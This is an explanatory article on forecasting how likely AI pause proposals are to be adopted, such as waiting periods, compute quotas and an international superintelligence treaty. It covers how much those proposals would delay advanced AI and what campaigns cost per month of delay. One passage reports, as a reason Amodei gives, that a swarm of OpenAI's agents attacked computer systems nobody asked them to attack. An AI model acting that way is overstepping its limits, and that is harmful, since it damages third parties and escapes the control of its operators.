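# Forecasting the cost-effectiveness and expected delay of AI pause proposals

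## The pause proposals and the forecasting tools

An AI pause proposal is any measure meant to make advanced AI arrive later than it otherwise would. The term covers a full stop, a slowdown, and a waiting period that a company imposes on itself. Funders who want such a measure can pay for a campaign of lobbying, advocacy, research or diplomacy to get it adopted. Whether that money delays advanced AI depends on how much the campaign changes the chance of adoption and how much later advanced AI would arrive if the measure took effect. Nobody can look up either quantity, so forecasters estimate them. Funders can use these estimates to compare a modest rule that has a fair chance of passing with a sweeping one that probably won't pass.

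In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, pushed for a six-month halt to AI development, with Elon Musk among its backers, but the newspaper Dawn wrote that researchers' appeals of this kind had "little success". In 2026 the idea gained support inside the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") systems. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They left open whether and when anyone should use those tools, so the letter would not by itself delay development.

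In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He would not call his measures pause proposals, but they count as such in the broad sense because they are meant to delay dangerous capabilities.

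### The main proposals

The most complete list of options comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its staff spent the week after the open letter working out what the US government could require domestically.

The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary stop on frontier training, the computation that creates a model. Companies would have to spend all their computing power ("compute") on inference, which is running finished models, for outside customers. The group treats this as a stopgap and concedes that it would not halt all progress, since companies might generate training data early and store it, and human engineers would go on making inference more efficient. By December the group wanted to go further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*,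 called for a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then for hard bargaining over an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China.

People who otherwise want much the same thing disagree about whether one company should stop alone. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, favours a global pause if the world can get one, but objects that a cautious company that simply quits the race gives up a lead it could use for safety research just before the most dangerous step. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that a lone stop can be conditional. The company would halt frontier training, move its staff to products and to alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend),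 and start again if no rival followed. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's position in June was to favour a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. In November it did delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, while its other research continued.

A less drastic option is to set minimum shares of compute. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies devote at least 70% to outside customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would keep earning revenue, so the rule would cost them less than a stop. The 25% share is hard to enforce because much real work is both safety and capability research, and a regulator can hardly tell them apart. The group therefore proposes that companies publish the code and results of everything they run on their safety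 compute, so that a company that slips in capability research pays for all of it while its competitors share the benefit. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares, and companies would have to promise not to train on customers' data, since otherwise they could use inference to improve their models. The safety share might start as low as 5%, until regulators learn how much capability research gets through.

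Waiting periods act directly on the self-improvement loop. A company may train a new model, and even sell it, but may not use it for AI research until some time has passed. The AI Futures Project has proposed a wait of about nine months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier generally. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days points to commercial pressure. The mathematician Olle Häggström,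 who advocates stopping outright, found the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Lifland favoured keeping the waiting period but making it longer.

Waiting periods slow AI development most if AI is about to greatly speed up its own development, and hardly at all if it is not. The AI Futures Project considers this a political advantage, since people who doubt that a rapid take-off is coming have little reason to resist a rule they expect to change very little. Forecasters who agree on every detail of the rule can therefore still disagree widely about the delay it would cause.

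These rules all limit speed as a proxy for danger, whereas a maximum risk level would limit danger directly. Under the AI Futures Project's scheme, several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the existential risk that each company's operations will create over a coming period, and the government would average the estimates and hold the company below a ceiling. The group's illustrative ceiling is roughly 1% per month. It admits that this is enormously high compared with the standard for aircraft, where the US regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. The scheme would reward safer designs as well as slower ones, but it depends on judgements that companies will lobby hard to soften and that a hostile government could abuse. In July the group thought this would be the ideal regime if done well. By December Lifland preferred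 caps on research compute and was pointing readers to a newer post from the group that argued against a maximum risk level for now.

OpenAI made a related proposal on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, with safeguards in place before each step up. Altman said the limits would rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow, in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The delay would depend entirely on where the companies set the limits.

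The most far-reaching proposal is an international halt on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty to match. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under the United States and China that would

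- prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the count of arithmetic steps in a run), and approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴;
- forbid clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities;
- track new chips from the factory onward, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the monitoring.

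The ceiling is deliberately low, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, already exceeds it. The halt could last decades, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. The AI Futures Project has a milder international plan, *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* described as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Under this plan, companies in several countries would keep scaling up their systems, slowly and in the open, and superintelligence would arrive around 2040.

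### The case against pausing

Opponents most often point to China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, said in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge and that AI companies can regulate themselves. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, relayed his remarks from Reuters. Amodei shares part of this worry. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. There is also little sign of agreement from China. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said at a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier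 Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a South China Morning Post report.

Supporters of pacing answer that the United States has room to slow down, though they disagree about how much. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project says about a year, arguing that much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and algorithms and would slow down too. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that the lead in research matters less than the American advantage in compute, which he puts at about nine to one. Part of the disagreement over China is therefore about how long a rival would need to catch up, which can be forecast.

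A different objection is that a pause might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", and that never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate existential risk. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks the risk of a very long stop is low because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. Neither gives a probability. One would be useful because even a small chance of a fifty-year stop would dominate any average of the delay. A campaigner who reported that average as a success would be counting the outcome wolajacy fears as a benefit.

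### The forecasting systems

A forecasting system is any organised way of producing probabilities. Five kinds are relevant to pause proposals.

| System | Where the numbers come from | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Selected specialists or practised forecasters who all answer the same questions | Each member's probability or date, and usually the median |
| Forecasting platform | A website, such as Metaculus, where many people post forecasts and revise them | A running combined forecast |
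| Prediction market | Traders who buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens | A price: 12 cents for a contract that pays $1 suggests a probability of about 12% |
| Language-model forecaster | An AI model that reads the question and, often, recent news | A probability, usually with written reasons |
| Simulation model | Equations for how compute, researchers and AI labour drive progress | Arrival dates with and without a given rule |

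Simulation models can estimate how much delay a rule would cause, but not whether Congress will pass it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added Amodei's waiting period to the AI Futures Project's model and calculated the resulting delay. The assumptions in such a model are visible, so a critic can change one and see how the result changes. A panel, a platform, a market or a language model can address both questions, but a bare probability from any of them may rest on reasoning that nobody can inspect.

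### Probability, conditions and averages

A probability expresses how likely someone thinks an event is. If a forecaster is reliable, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% probability will happen. A conditional forecast is a probability or a date that holds only under a stated assumption. An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives a 10% chance that Congress will enact a 60-day waiting period by the end of 2027. She then makes a conditional forecast. If the law passes, she sees a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives four months later than it would have, a 40% chance that companies evade the rule and nothing changes, and a 10% chance that the law backfires and advanced AI arrives two months sooner. The expected delay, given that the law passes, is

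0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.8 months.

However, the law will probably not pass. If a failed bill does not change the arrival date, the expected delay over all outcomes is 0.10 × 1.8 = 0.18 months, or between five and six days. A funder can use this figure to compare one gamble with another, but it is not a prediction, because no outcome on her list is a delay of that length.

### From a budget to a cost per month

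The same arithmetic links money to delay, starting with a budget. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) lists three things the budget might pay for: pressing AI companies to slow down without government involvement, lobbying the state of California, and, after a major incident, lobbying Congress or the White House. California can act only if federal law permits it. Amodei wants any federal bill to serve mainly as a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

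The next step is to estimate the uplift in adoption, which is the chance of adoption with the budget minus the chance without it. A campaign for a law that would have passed anyway has no uplift, even if the law is good.

Enforcing the rule causes the delay. To measure that delay, a forecaster needs a milestone, which is a defined AI capability such as the full automation of AI research, and a baseline date, which is when the milestone would arrive without the rule. The enforced delay is how much later the milestone would arrive if everyone covered by the rule obeyed it. The net delay is the enforced delay minus the time lost to evasion, progress by developers outside the rule, and catch-up growth once the rule ends.

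Dividing a campaign's budget by the expected delay it produces gives the cost per month of delay. In the invented example, a campaign costs $900,000 and raises the chance of the law from 10% to 15%. The expected delay from the campaign is 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09 months, so the cost is $10 million per month of delay, excluding any cost to the economy. If the same $900,000 went to a campaign for an international halt with a net delay of five years, an uplift of only 0.15 percentage points, or about one chance in 670, would match the waiting period's cost per month of delay. If the true uplift is 0.05 points, the halt campaign costs three times as much per month of delay as the waiting-period campaign, and if it is 0.45 points, it costs a third as much.

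## Writing questions that can be answered and compared

A cost per month of delay combines forecasters' answers to several questions, and loose wording can change those answers considerably. The forecasting platform Metaculus recommends a "clairvoyance test" in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, crediting it to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The writer imagines giving the question to someone who can truly see the future. If that person could not say definitively whether the event happened, the question needs more work.

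"Will there be an AI pause?" fails the test. To fix it, a writer has to specify who is campaigning and with what budget, what counts as adoption and by what deadline, the milestone and baseline date used to measure the delay, and who decides the outcome. The example here is the $900,000 campaign for a 60-day waiting period, again with invented figures.

### The campaign and its budget

Suppose a funder asks how likely "a campaign for a waiting period" is to succeed. One forecaster pictures a small non-profit briefing congressional staff, while another counts everyone who wants the waiting period, including Anthropic, whose chief executive proposed it, and gives a much higher probability. A better wording names the organisation, the activity, the legislature and the dates, such as "the briefings for members of Congress that Organisation A will run from 1 February to 31 December 2027, excluding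 lobbying by AI companies".

"A budget of $900,000" could mean all the money the campaign has, or $900,000 on top of what it has already raised. The effect per dollar also depends on the size of the sum. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, a 2026 exercise by a company that sells AI forecasts, covers 18 organisations that were seeking money for AI safety work. For each one, the company's forecaster estimated the chance of an outcome by a set date if a donor gave nothing, part of the sum sought or all of it. The forecast chance that ten sitting members of Congress would sign PauseAI US's public letter by the end of 2028 was 7% with nothing, 10% with $100,000 and 15% with $450,000. Each percentage point therefore costs about $33,000 for the first $100,000 and $70,000 for the remaining $350,000.

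The question also has to specify what happens if the funder refuses. In that exercise, "nothing" meant that this donor gave nothing while others might still give. FutureSearch's sample code for *Forecast a Decision* instead has the forecaster assume that no other funder makes up for a refusal. This estimates what the work itself achieves. A funder who wants to know what her own money changes should let other donors react. She should also specify whether she will announce the grant, because a public grant can attract more donors. A repaired wording is "$900,000 on top of all money secured by 31 January 2027, announced publicly, compared with a refusal after which other donors act as they normally would". The question should make clear that the funder is making a choice, since FutureSearch warns that forecasters may otherwise treat the grant as evidence that the campaign was already promising.

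### Adoption and the deadline

The answer to "Will AI companies adopt a waiting period?" depends on whether Anthropic's voluntary one counts. In the passage Häggström quotes, that period lasts 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". The wording doesn't specify when training ends, or whether the frontier is Anthropic's own or the whole industry's. Amodei's proposed law is similarly vague. It would cover a new model "with significantly greater capabilities", but Lifland, in modelling its effect, generously assumed that it would apply to every incremental improvement. A company that improved its models in many small steps might obey the law as Amodei words it and hardly slow down.

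The word "pause" is even vaguer. Some forecasters would apply it to Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributed to safety and security concerns. Lifland's modelling suggests that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

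Congress may pass a precisely drafted bill that a court then blocks, and a rule may be in force while nobody checks whether companies obey it. A writer should ask separately for the chance that the bill passes, that the rule is in force, and that auditors confirm compliance. A forecaster might answer 10%, 7% and 4%. The numbers can't rise from one stage to the next, so a forecaster whose numbers do rise has misread the question. The repaired wording for the middle stage is "a federal statute is in force that forbids covered companies to use any new frontier model for AI research for at least 60 days after training".

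Vague deadlines such as "within a year or so" are easy to fix. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* calls for absolute dates because people may read a question long after it was written. A less obvious problem is that the deadline may fall after the milestone that the pause is meant to delay. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will probably become able to take over AI research entirely in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down substantially. FutureSearch gave its campaigns until the end of 2028. If the tenth member of Congress signed PauseAI US's letter late that year, the forecast would come true, but the capability that the signatories wanted to delay could already have arrived. A safer wording is "in force by 11:59 p.m. Washington time on 31 December 2027, and before the milestone".

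### The milestone and the baseline date

*Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, gives "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example of a term with many different meanings. The choice of milestone changes the measured delay even when everyone agrees on the rule. Lifland expects a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, but the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock put the delay to superintelligence from a 60-day wait at 126 days. A campaign could thus double its apparent effect by choosing a later milestone, so a funder who compares campaigns has to measure them all against the same one.

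The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would prefer. Its "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives when a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an easier milestone, the "Automated Coder", as the point when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These definitions are clear, but no company is likely to face either choice, so there may be no event that settles the question. A forecasting question could instead rely on assessors by asking for "the first date on which two of three named outside assessors conclude that a company's AI systems alone would do AI research at least as well as the best human team without AI".

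The question "How much later will the milestone arrive?" doesn't specify a baseline date. One forecaster may compare the statute with a world in which nobody slows down, as Lifland and colleagues assume in their 2027 forecast, while another may compare it with the world she expects, in which some companies already wait voluntarily. In Gould and Bostock's calculation, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. If every leading company already waited 14 days, a 60-day law would add about 89 days of delay, rather than the 126 it would add if none did. The second comparison is the right one for a funder, so the question should define the baseline as "the date on which the milestone would arrive if this statute did not take effect and everything else went as you expect". Forecasters will have different baseline dates, so each should state her own.

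However it is worded, a question about delay cannot fully pass the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant sees only the future that happens and a delay compares that future with one that doesn't. The best a writer can do is ask for two dates, one with the statute and one without. The organisers can then score one forecast against what happens and annul the other, meaning they cancel it without scoring it.

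### Who decides the outcome

In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal products for less than $100. When the bet came due, the meanings of "regularly" and "restaurant" were unclear, and an arbiter had to define them more precisely. A pause question that resolves "according to credible reports" is open to the same dispute, because one forecaster may trust a company's press release while another trusts only a regulator's findings.

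FutureSearch's forecast for ControlAI, another campaign group, shows how much a forecast can depend on which evidence is accepted. ControlAI claims more than 125 supporters among British parliamentarians and more than 30 among Canadian ones. The question was whether its public campaign statements would list 250 sitting parliamentarians from the European Parliament and the G7 countries other than the United States by the end of 2028. FutureSearch's forecaster counted only sitting members whom ControlAI lists by name, which made the starting total 120 to 130, and estimated a 39% chance if the donor gave nothing. Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, had the same criteria but accepted the claimed totals and estimated 55%.

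Metaculus lets only its own administrators decide outcomes, and it normally rejects questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. In that time, an administrator can check whether a statute is in force, but not whether several companies have obeyed it, so a funder who wants an answer about compliance will probably have to pay for a panel. The platform's checklist also warns against outcomes that depend on someone saying particular words. For example, "Will Anthropic announce a pause?" would depend on whether Amodei uses the word "pause", which he rejects while his company delays a training run. A better wording is "a named panel of three decides by majority from the statute, court rulings and the regulator's inspection reports, and if the regulator publishes no reports, compliance counts as unconfirmed".

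### Why the probability of a pause is not comparable

Two well-written questions may still cover events of very different sizes. According to the AI Futures Project, the slowdown in *AI 2040* would delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. That is about thirty times as long as Gould and Bostock's four months for the waiting period. If both count as "a pause", a forecaster who gives the waiting period a 10% chance and a ten-year treaty a 1% chance seems to favour the waiting period by ten to one.

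Graded outcomes solve this. The forecaster divides 100% among bands of net delay, instead of giving one probability of a pause, and gives a typical delay for each band. The bands are the same for every proposal. The waiting-period figures in this table match the earlier example, in which the law had a 10% chance of passing. The treaty figures are also invented.

| Net delay | Typical delay | 60-day waiting period | Ten-year treaty |
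|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone comes sooner | −2 months | 1% | 0.1% |
| No change | 0 | 94% | 99.1% |
| Up to 6 months | 4 months | 5% | 0.1% |
| 6 months to 2 years | 15 months | 0% | 0.2% |
| 2 to 10 years | 72 months | 0% | 0.4% |
| More than 10 years | 120 months | 0% | 0.1% |

The expected delay is again 0.18 months for the waiting period, and it is 0.44 months for the treaty. The treaty is a tenth as likely to take effect but has more than twice the expected delay. That result is sensitive to the value used for the top band, which has no upper limit. The table uses the band's minimum of ten years. If the forecaster thought fifty years more typical, the treaty's expected delay would rise to 0.92 months.

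### The AI Pathways workshop

Forecasters had already tried to compare AI policies in this way in 2023, at a two-day workshop called AI Pathways run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes its design. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how fast AI took off and how far companies and countries cooperated. Specialists in AI and policy named developments that would push the world towards each scenario. For the twenty or so most important developments, the organisers looked for relevant US policies and agreements between companies, and wrote questions about them.

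About 20 people took part, in teams that each included specialists and at least one Metaculus Pro Forecaster. Each question received only five or six forecasts on average. The organisers reported the median and cautioned that the numbers had "low to moderate resilience".

Most of the questions took one of two forms. Some asked how likely a policy was with and without an earlier event. For instance, participants gave US limits on training compute a 30% chance by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if not. Others asked how likely a dangerous development was with and without a policy. The best-known example concerns restricting APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model, so that AI agents could not call language models to improve themselves. Participants gave such restrictions a 7% chance by 2027. They put the chance that agents would recursively improve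 the software around their language models at 90% without the restrictions and 67% with them.

Metaculus concluded that raising the chance of API restrictions could have a high impact for people worried about self-improving agents. The forecasts imply that if a campaign raised the chance of restrictions by ten percentage points, the chance of self-improvement would fall by roughly 2.3 points (0.10 × 23). But nobody at the workshop forecast how much a campaign would raise the chance of restrictions or how much it would cost.

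It doesn't show the length of any delay either. A fall from 90% to 67% might mean that the restrictions prevent self-improvement or only postpone it, and the published figures don't include a date for self-improvement. Measuring a delay would have required participants to say when the probability reaches the same level with and without the policy. If it reached 67% in 2028 without restrictions and in 2030 with them, the delay at that level would be two years.

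The deadlines in the published report are also imprecise. The API restrictions had to come "by 2027", while a joint statement by three of the largest AI companies, which participants gave a 50% chance, had to come "before 2027". In early December 2026, the restrictions had less than a month left if "by 2027" means "before 2027", but almost thirteen months if it includes 2027.

### A delay inside a definition

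Metaculus defined "meaningful" policy action as action that reduces existential risk non-trivially, so nobody can say whether such action has happened without first working out whether it reduced that risk. Matthew Barnett, who argued in 2023 against pushing for a long pause, also built an effect into a definition. He put the chance of an "indefinite pause" at between 10% and 50%, defining it as legal restrictions that have no fixed, predictable expiry date and that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire.

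This definition covers restrictions that nobody calls a pause. Barnett's examples come from nuclear power. Germany announced a three-month moratorium in 2011 that became part of a complete phase-out. American law still permits new nuclear plants, but the country's nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990. A question about a law ordering an indefinite halt would miss AI restrictions that developed in either way.

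However, Barnett's single number combines the chance of adoption with the length of the delay. Suppose one forecaster thinks restrictions are 60% likely and have an even chance of holding for more than ten years, while another thinks they are 30% likely and certain to hold that long. Both would answer 30%, but the first forecast supports spending on enforcement and the second supports spending on getting the restrictions passed. A nine-year halt would also count as no pause. The estimate has no deadline, and nobody could check it until more than ten years after a laissez-faire date that can't be observed.

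Graded outcomes let a forecaster keep Barnett's threshold without these problems. She first estimates the chance that the restrictions take effect by a certain date, then the chance that the delay falls in the band above ten years.

### A question set to reuse

The following set applies these repairs to the waiting period. The organisation, sums and dates are placeholders. Every forecaster should receive the same definitions:

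- The campaign is the programme of congressional briefings that Organisation A will run from 1 February to 31 December 2027. Lobbying by AI companies and other groups is not part of it.
- The grant is $900,000 on top of all money that Organisation A has secured by 31 January 2027. The funder decides that day, announces her decision publicly and cannot reverse it. If she refuses, other donors act as they normally would.
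- The statute is a US federal law that forbids covered companies to use a new frontier model, including an incremental update, for AI research until 60 days after they report the end of its training to a regulator. Covered companies are those that spent more than $1 billion on compute in the previous year. A law that lets the regulator grant secret exemptions does not count.
- The deadline is 11:59 p.m. Washington time on 31 December 2027, or the arrival of the milestone if that comes first.
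- The milestone is the first date on which two of three named outside assessors conclude that a company's AI systems alone would do AI research at least as well as the best human team without AI.
- The panel consists of three named people who decide all other outcomes by majority, using the statute, court rulings and the regulator's reports. If they cannot establish by 31 March 2028 that an event happened, it counts as not having happened.

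The forecasters then answer six questions:

1. If the funder makes the grant, what is the probability that, by the deadline, (a) Congress has enacted the statute, (b) the statute is in force, and (c) auditors have confirmed that every covered company obeys it?
2. What are the same three probabilities if she refuses?
3. Suppose the statute never takes effect and everything else goes as you expect. By what dates does the milestone have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived?
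4. Suppose the statute takes effect on 1 July 2027, for reasons unrelated to progress in AI, and every covered company obeys it. What are the three dates now?
5. Suppose the statute takes effect on that date for the same reasons, but companies, regulators and foreign developers behave as you expect. What are the three dates, and how would you divide 100% among the six bands of net delay? Give a typical delay for each band.
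6. If the statute does not take effect, how many months sooner or later does the milestone arrive because of the campaign?

The uplift is answer 1(b) minus answer 2(b). The enforced delay is the gap between the 50% dates in questions 3 and 4, and question 5 gives the net delay. Question 6 covers campaigns that fail but still speed up or slow down AI, for example by provoking opponents. Without the phrase "for reasons unrelated to progress in AI", forecasters might credit the statute with the effects of whatever caused it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains this problem.

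To compare the waiting period with an international halt, a funder would replace the campaign, the grant and the statute in her questions and keep the milestone, the baseline question and the bands. She should also keep the deadline, even if the treaty has almost no chance of meeting it. If she extends the deadline to 2030 for the treaty, she needs new forecasts for the waiting period with that deadline too.

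## Choosing the forecasters and combining their answers

The six questions cover a vote in Congress, the arrival date of an AI capability, and the difference a law would make to that date. No group of forecasters has a proven record on all three, and experts often disagree. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts held fundamentally different views of how the Cold War was going. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AI specialists with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. The answer a funder gets from a single expert therefore depends largely on which expert she chooses.

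### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly placed near the top of forecasting tournaments, usually without special knowledge of the subject. Hiring a team takes weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Alexander's July essay on Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared 80 superforecasters with 89 domain experts. Over four months in 2022, both groups made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and revised their answers. The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group assigned to AI achievements that later happened.

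| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four results are weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because rapid progress in language models explains all of them. The experts may also have been optimistic about their own fields rather than better informed. They expected renewable hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved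 questions.

Low expectations of AI progress lead to late baseline dates. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, put the tournament's forecasts into a model built by the research group Epoch. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest AI training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch's extrapolation of past trends gave 34% to 91%. The model's median date for transformative AI, which would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, was 2036 with Epoch's own inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' inputs implied a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, they said 3.75%. A funder should therefore ask forecasters for both the overall date and the assumptions behind it, and ask them to reconcile the two if they conflict.

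*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that when political events are rare, forecasters who habitually predict no change look skilled until an event happens. Suppose a pause law has a 2% chance of passing each year. It then has an 82% chance of not passing in the next ten years, and if it doesn't pass, a forecaster who said 0.1% every year will have a better record than one who correctly said 2%. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. A good record is a reason to believe a superforecaster who calls a law unlikely, but it hardly helps to decide whether the chance is 0.1% or 2%, and the cost per month of delay can depend on which is right.

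### Open platforms and prediction markets

An open platform can attract many forecasters cheaply. Metaculus offers $5,000 in prizes for its autumn 2026 Cup, in which participants get new questions each week for about four months. However, participants choose which questions to answer, and few are likely to choose one about a single organisation's congressional briefings. Platform forecasts about AI have also changed drastically. Sarma and colleagues report that, on questions with Metaculus-style criteria, the predicted arrival of artificial general intelligence has moved from about 50 years away to five.

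*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reviews research in which prediction market prices often match or beat polls on identical questions. The markets work less well for events with about a 1% chance of happening. Suppose a contract on an international AI treaty trades at 3 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 1 cent. To bet against the treaty, she has to lock up 97 cents until the deadline for an expected profit of 2 cents. If the deadline is two years away, she would earn more from a savings account, so the price can stay too high.

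Few people trade on obscure questions, so a funder may have to put up money to attract traders. A campaigner can also push the price up cheaply when there are few traders. Alexander reports that the founder of an AI forecasting company turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which suggests that many prices there were wrong. He also warns that some traders exploit gaps between a contract's exact wording and its obvious meaning.

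### Language-model forecasters

Language models have made forecasts much cheaper. Alexander paid $8 for FutureSearch's system to spend five minutes estimating the chance that the US rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, a system from the rival company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but nobody can check the forecasts against the outcome until 2040.

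Questions that resolve within months give better evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest contest between ten professional forecasters picked by Metaculus and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain, though four of the ten beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

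In the spring 2026 contest, which Metaculus scored on 99 shared questions, the bots did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions and slightly better on numerical ones. These samples are small, but the weakness on yes-or-no questions matters for pause proposals because whether Congress passes a law is one of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a different comparison, ForecastBench. In July, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and platforms. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts came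 from a single round in 2024. The institute had already warned that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for this autumn.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a problem that matters more to a pause funder. Forecasters see the current market price on ForecastBench's market questions, and none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price. A system could therefore get a respectable score by copying it. That wouldn't work for a question about a $900,000 campaign for a waiting period, because the question has no market price.

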